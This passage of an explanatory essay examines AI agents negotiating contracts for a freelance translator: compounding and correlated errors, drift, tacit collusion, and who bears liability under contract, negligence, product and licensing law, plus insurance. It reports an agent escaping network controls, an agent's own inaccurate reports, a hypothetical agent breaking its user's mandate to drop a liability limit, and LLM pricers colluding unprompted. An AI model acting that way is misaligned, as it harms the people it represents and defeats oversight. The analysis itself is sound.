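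OpenAI turned to outside restrictions on its models, though such restrictions can have gaps. The company paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network controls. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

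Records are a weaker safeguard than restrictions. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the records from Google's payment protocol don't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. Records would still let the translator discover an unwanted amendment to a retainer before the next invoice. These records should come from the signing service and the client, since GPT-6.1 Astra's own reports were part of the problem.

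### How small risks add up

A mistake rate that seems acceptable for one negotiation may not be acceptable for an agent that never stops. If each change to a contract has a chance p of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the translator's agent manages 20 contracts, including those with her other clients, her phone company and her insurer, and each change has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful error. If each contract changes once a year, she has an 18% chance of at least one harmful error that year. The chance rises to 55% with quarterly changes and 91% with monthly changes, which total 240 a year. To keep the risk at 5% with monthly changes, the agent could make a harmful error only about once in 4,700 changes.

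The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one contract doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. That is doubtful when the same model handles them all. In an extreme case, all 20 contracts contain the same unusual payment clause, and the model has a 1% chance of misreading it in all of them and otherwise reads it correctly. The chance of any error in one round of changes then falls from 18% to 1%, but an error would affect all 20 contracts. The average number of errors is the same, but the losses occur together.

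A faulty update from a provider with 100,000 users could put the same bad term into thousands of contracts in a day. The provider's users also share its models' bargaining weaknesses. Liang and Xu found that a provider's models tended to favour the same side, either buyers or sellers, so a freelancer who uses the same agent for all her clients can't expect good and bad results to cancel out.

Using a second model to check the first also helps less when both make the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose a second model checks the translator's 240 changes. If it misses 10% of the first model's errors, her yearly risk of an uncaught error falls from 91% to 21%. If it misses 60% because it makes the same mistakes, the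 risk is still 76%. A check in ordinary code is a better partner for a language model than a second model is, because it is likely to fail in different places.

She can also limit the cost of each error. If amendments expired after 30 days unless she confirmed them, a mistaken $10 cut in her rate would cost her at most about $200. Renegotiating only on set dates would also leave fewer chances for error.

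### Slow drift

Even an agent that makes no identifiable error can leave a freelancer with a contract she never agreed to. Suppose she lets the agent accept any change that costs her less than $25 a month, to keep the client happy. Each month the client asks for one small, lasting favour, such as an extra round of corrections or a slightly later payment, and each favour costs her $20 a month from then on. The agent stays within its authority every time, but after 12 favours the retainer is worth $240 a month less to her, a fifth of her pay, and she has lost $1,560 over the year.

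This can happen without the client planning it, because its own agent may have learned that small requests succeed. The translator's agent can make the drift worse if it treats the amendments it has accepted as evidence of what she wants. It would then conclude that she doesn't mind extra corrections, although she has never seen the requests.

The remedy is for the agent to compare each proposal with the last version she approved herself, not with the version now in force. The second $20 favour would then count as a $40 change, and the agent would have to ask her. She should set that baseline for the whole package and review it at fixed dates. The experiments described above can't show how often drift would happen. Bansal and colleagues note that their market was static, with no agent learning from earlier deals, and Zhu and colleagues' negotiations each ended with a single sale.

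### Tacit collusion

Agents might also keep prices away from the competitive level without being told to. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals do this without an agreement, usually because each has learned that undercutting the others starts a price war. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let language models set prices for competing firms in a simulation. The models soon charged more than competitive prices, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of those instructions affected how high the prices went.

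Collusion between agents could hurt or help the translator. If the agents of several translation buyers learn not to outbid one another, every client may offer her $60. If she is one of hundreds of freelancers using the same agent, and it learns to hold out for $70, she gains at the clients' expense. She might also face legal trouble, because freelancers are businesses and competition law generally forbids businesses to fix prices together. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown predicts that collusion among competitors' agents will become a source of disputes, but it provides no measurements.

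In Fish and colleagues' simulation, sellers repeatedly posted prices that the other sellers could see. Tacit collusion may be harder to sustain in private retainer negotiations, where agents have less information about each other's prices to react to. A shared provider could undo that protection by pooling its users' confidential rates. It would be safer to keep each user's terms separate and use only public or properly aggregated prices as market data. Agents could also exchange information directly, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of unintended communication between agents. The translator can't detect any of this from her own contract, because a collusive rate of $60 looks the same as a market rate of $60. Detecting it would take a regulator or researcher who can compare many contracts.

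## Who pays for a bad contract

Suppose the retainer limits the translator's liability to three months' fees, or $3,600. Her mandate requires the agent to ask before it touches that clause, but the agent removes the limit in return for another $3 an hour. Two months later she mistranslates a setting in the manual for a medical device, and the client has to withdraw and reprint it at a cost of $20,000. She never told the client about her agent's limits, so the amendment probably binds her. She would have owed $3,600 for her mistake anyway, so the most she could expect the provider to repay is the $16,400 that the agent's change added.

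The translator has several possible claims under existing law, but most of them are poorly suited to a loss like hers. Anthropic slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*).

### What the provider's terms leave her

A court would start with the terms the translator accepted when she signed up. Proskauer notes that makers of early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and asked users to indemnify them, which means covering the makers' losses if someone else sued them. Under a clause like that, the translator might have to pay the provider's legal bill as well as her own if the client sued them both.

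Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* compares the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026. All four left the user with the risk of relying on the output, and a paid subscription made no real difference. Google limited its liability to the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees. xAI, which makes Grok, limited its liability to $100 or the fees paid. If the translator's provider used a formula like Google's and charged her $20 a month, she could recover at most $240, about 1.5% of her loss. xAI also prohibited "high-stakes automated decisions" affecting people's legal or material rights, so a user who let Grok renegotiate a retainer might be breaking the terms.

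Her provider is more likely to be a smaller company that builds its agent on one of these models. The provider can promise her more than the model company does, but if the model made the mistake, the provider may be unable to recover much of the loss from the model company.

Courts don't enforce every exclusion. Proskauer notes that online terms sometimes fail because the company hid them or because they are unconscionable. American courts also generally refuse to let a company exclude liability for fraud or gross negligence. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects businesses as well, and a company that limits its liability for negligence has to show that the limit is reasonable. A judge considers, among other things, whether the company could have insured itself. A $240 limit on software sold as a contract negotiator might well fail that test, but challenging it in court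 could cost the translator much of the $16,400.

### Negligence

If the terms don't block her claim, she has to show that the provider owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. The breach seems fairly easy to show here, because the mandate put the liability clause off limits and a few lines of code comparing the old wording with the new could have stopped the agent from signing. The provider could better argue that it didn't cause her loss if it had sent her a summary of the amendment and she had ignored it for two months.

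Her main problem is that she lost only money, without any injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and English and American courts usually don't award damages for it in negligence cases. They expect people to divide financial risks by contract, and they worry that one careless act could lead to endless claims.

Courts make an exception for people who take responsibility for someone else's affairs, such as accountants. In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that a bank could be liable for a careless credit reference. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A provider that advertises an agent to look after people's contracts seems to take on that kind of responsibility, but its disclaimer would probably protect it as the bank's did, unless the disclaimer was unreasonable.

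In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Consumer law and defective products

Consumer law overrides many of the exclusions in a provider's terms, but EU consumer law mostly protects people acting outside their trade, so the translator would have stronger rights if the agent had ruined her home phone contract. Some American statutes are broader. In Texas, a business with assets under $25 million can sue over deceptive practices. This could help a Texas freelancer whose provider had advertised that its agent never exceeds its limits.

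A regulator can also act against false advertising. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Such an order may protect future customers, but it wouldn't give the translator her $16,400.

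The EU's new Product Liability Directive initially looks more promising, because a claimant has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

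But the directive doesn't cover pure economic loss. It also excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even part of the time. If the agent permanently deleted the translator's family photos while tidying her mailbox, she could claim the cost of restoring them, but she couldn't claim for the loss of the glossary she uses for the client's documents. To recover the $16,400, she would have to rely on contract or negligence claims under national law, which the directive leaves in place. American product liability law generally has much the same limits.

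### When a company's own system gives the wrong answer

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot case mentioned earlier, a customer did recover a purely financial loss. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, kept a screenshot of the chatbot telling him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip.

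British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had negligently misinformed Moffatt and awarded him C$650.88 plus interest and fees. He had no reason to think that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't produce the relevant wording, so the case is little guide to whether a well-drafted disclaimer would protect a company.

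The translator could use the same argument if the client's agent promised her $66 an hour and the client then refused to honour the rate. She could also use it against her provider if its app had assured her that the agent couldn't change her liability clause and she had relied on that. But in the dispute over the $20,000, the argument favours the client, because the translator's own agent gave up the limit.

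Courts aren't bound to follow the tribunal, but some later rulings point the same way. Two weeks after the Air Canada decision, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible when its automated system wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software. She accepted that Workday could be the legal agent of employers that had delegated applicant screening to it. The ruling came early in the case and under employment law, but it shows that a provider can't always avoid responsibility by saying it only supplied a tool.

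### Holding the provider to a broker's duties

The translator would have a much simpler claim if a human broker had given up the liability limit against her instructions. *AI agent agency* lists a human agent's duties as loyalty, obedience, care and candour. Ignoring an instruction breaches the duty of obedience, and the broker would normally have to compensate her for the loss. The law firm ZwillGen warns that using software instead of professionals risks replacing these duties with product liability. Someone with a purely financial loss would be much worse off under product liability.

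Several proposals would therefore put the duties on the company behind the software. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy agents for consumers, especially in areas such as finance and health care. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes three roles a provider could take: a fiduciary that must put the user's interests first, a technology supplier that leaves all the risk with the user, or a contractor with only the duties in its contract. Consumer Reports thinks a fiduciary might attract more customers. That may be optimistic, since the people in Anthropic's experiments couldn't tell when a weaker agent had cost them money.

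Loyal Agents' draft contract makes the provider the user's "actual legal agent" and treats the AI as the provider's tool. The provider must carry out the user's instructions, act with care and disclose conflicts of interest. It can't steer the user towards products that mainly benefit the provider, and it must keep records that show whether it complied. If the AI exceeds its authority, the provider pays. The translator could therefore claim the $16,400, but if her mandate had let the AI trade away the limit, she would bear the loss. The draft also makes the user responsible for checking the AI's actions from time to time, so the provider might argue that the translator should have noticed the amendment.

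Section 10 of UETA covers a person's errors when using the other side's software, so the draft looks wrong to treat it as letting a user cancel a deal that her own agent didn't let her review. The provider can promise the translator a refund, but it can't release her from her contract with the client. The draft also doesn't require the provider to hold insurance, so a small provider might accept liability and be unable to pay.

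If providers accepted these duties and one user in 100 lost $16,400 each year, covering those losses would cost $164 per user, more than two-thirds of a $240 subscription. At one in 1,000, it would cost $16.40. (Both rates are invented.) Providers would then have a good reason to stop their agents from handling liability clauses at all, which would suit the translator.

Forkast raises two other objections, that a duty of loyalty conflicts with business models built on commissions and that regulators would struggle to check whether hidden incentives had influenced an agent. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if an AI is too opaque for a company to keep loyal, that is a reason not to release it rather than a reason not to regulate it. This reply works well for commissions, which a company can refuse or disclose, but less well for honest mistakes. However,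 a duty of care requires only reasonable precautions, and lawyers and brokers already work under one.

The duties may also conflict. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a similar proposal for online platforms, partly because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. Brokerages have shareholders too, though, and a statute could put the customer first. Conflicts are harder to resolve when one provider runs the agents on both sides. A lawyer usually can't represent both parties in a negotiation, or can do so only with their informed consent. A provider with millions of users could hardly avoid representing both sides, and would at least have to keep each side's information separate.

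An agent's loyalty to its client can also conflict with fairness to others. NDTV Profit reports that in Anthropic's book-trading experiment, cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone could get one. That may be good for the group, but a broker who did it without asking would be giving away the client's money. The translator should decide how generous her agent can be.

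### Testing agents before they act for people

According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers have suggested a certification that would try to prevent the loss instead of repaying it. In their proposed test of whether an agent understands the person it represents, the translator's agent could have to predict her answers to a dozen possible trades, including whether she would give up her liability limit for $3 an hour. If it got that one wrong, she would find out before her client made the offer.

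The pass mark would be hard to choose. Anthropic's agents scored 61% on their users' taste in books, which is fine for choosing a book but worrying for a liability clause. Understanding her wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent broke a rule she had written down. An exam would also have to test whether the agent obeys its limits when a tempting offer falls just outside them.

A provider can replace its model overnight, so each new version would need its own exam, whereas a broker who passes is still the same person the next day. A certificate could also make it harder for the translator to win in court, because the provider would present it as proof of care. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that people can trust human agents they can't fully supervise because those agents have fiduciary duties and can be held accountable. An exam alone doesn't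 create those duties or that accountability.

### Is the agent practising law without a licence?

American states restrict legal practice to licensed lawyers. Definitions of legal practice vary but usually include giving legal advice and drafting legal documents for other people. In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that asking an AI agent to negotiate and draft a supplier contract is "a textbook UPL [unauthorised practice of law] violation". He suspects that a court would probably throw out a contract drafted by two agents.

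Some cases support him. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practised law, because the program chose which legal exemptions a user should claim. In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri let customers pursue a similar claim against LegalZoom, a company that prepares legal documents online.

Other authorities have taken the opposite view. South Carolina's Supreme Court approved LegalZoom's service in 2014. After a federal judge in Texas banned the program Quicken Family Lawyer in 1999, the state legislature promptly exempted software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer. North Carolina passed a law in 2016 that allows interactive document websites under certain conditions. In a 2015 case about overtime pay for document review, a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that a person doing work that a machine could do entirely isn't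 practising law.

Rinehart concedes that people can draft their own contracts. If the agent is the translator's tool, as most of the law on automated contracts assumes, she is drafting her own contract when she uses it. People without law degrees, such as sales managers and literary agents, also negotiate for others every day. Changing a rate from $60 to $63 takes no legal judgment, but advising her to give up a liability limit does, so a provider whose agent gives that advice is taking a greater risk.

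The prediction that courts would throw out the contract looks even weaker. The rules punish the unlicensed practitioner, and a court may refuse to enforce that person's fee. But if the rules also cancelled the client's deals, the client could escape any bad one by pointing to the translator's software.

These rules might even help her recover the money. In 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that an unlicensed company that had prepared legal documents had to meet a lawyer's standard of care. If a court decided that her provider had practised law, she could argue that the provider should be liable for the mistake as a lawyer would be.

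Recent reforms give providers a safer way to offer such services. In 2020, Utah opened a supervised scheme that lets companies try new kinds of legal service, including software. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, and Washington approved its own trial in 2024. A provider that wants its agent to advise on liability clauses could apply to one of these schemes, but approval in Utah wouldn't protect it in Texas.

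### How businesses divide the risk

Companies that buy AI agents can negotiate terms that the translator has to accept as written. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends attaching to the contract a schedule of what the agent may do, which systems it may use and when a human has to approve. The schedule is much like the translator's mandate, except that the provider signs it too.

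Mayer Brown wrote this advice for providers, and a buyer's lawyer would dispute parts of it. The firm suggests that in fields that normally require a licence, the contract could describe the agent's output as "informational only" and require the customer to review important decisions. Those terms are hard to reconcile with an agent that signs amendments. The firm advises against disclaiming everything, because experienced customers take that as a sign that the provider doesn't trust its product. It prefers a limited promise that the agent will stay broadly within its defined scope, with exceptions for misuse, the customer's settings and failures in other companies' systems. Such a promise would cover the translator's lost liability limit, unless the provider could blame her settings. Her mandate consists entirely of settings she chose, so she would need a much narrower exception for settings.

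Business software contracts also commonly limit the provider's total liability to a year's fees, with a higher limit for certain losses such as data breaches. A company that pays $200,000 a year can recover up to $200,000, while the translator can recover at most $240 under the same formula. Her possible loss depends on what the agent can sign, not on what she pays for it. A limit tied to the contracts it manages would suit her better, and a translators' association might be able to negotiate one for its members.

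Insurance may be her best chance of getting most of the money back. Many translators have professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client claims for a mistake in their work. If hers covers the mistranslation and she pays the first $1,000 of any claim, the insurer pays the other $19,000, so the missing liability limit costs the insurer more than it costs her. Such policies often exclude extra liability that the policyholder takes on by contract. Removing a limit probably wouldn't fall under that exclusion, since it only restores the liability she would normally have had. A promise to indemnify the client against all losses might, and her agent could easily make one while bargaining over the same clause.

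Some insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Others see a new market, and in 2025 a company called Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. If the provider bought such a liability policy, it would help the translator only if the provider were liable to her, and the provider's terms probably exclude that. Before she switches the agent on, she should ask her own insurer in writing whether she is still covered if software changes her contracts.
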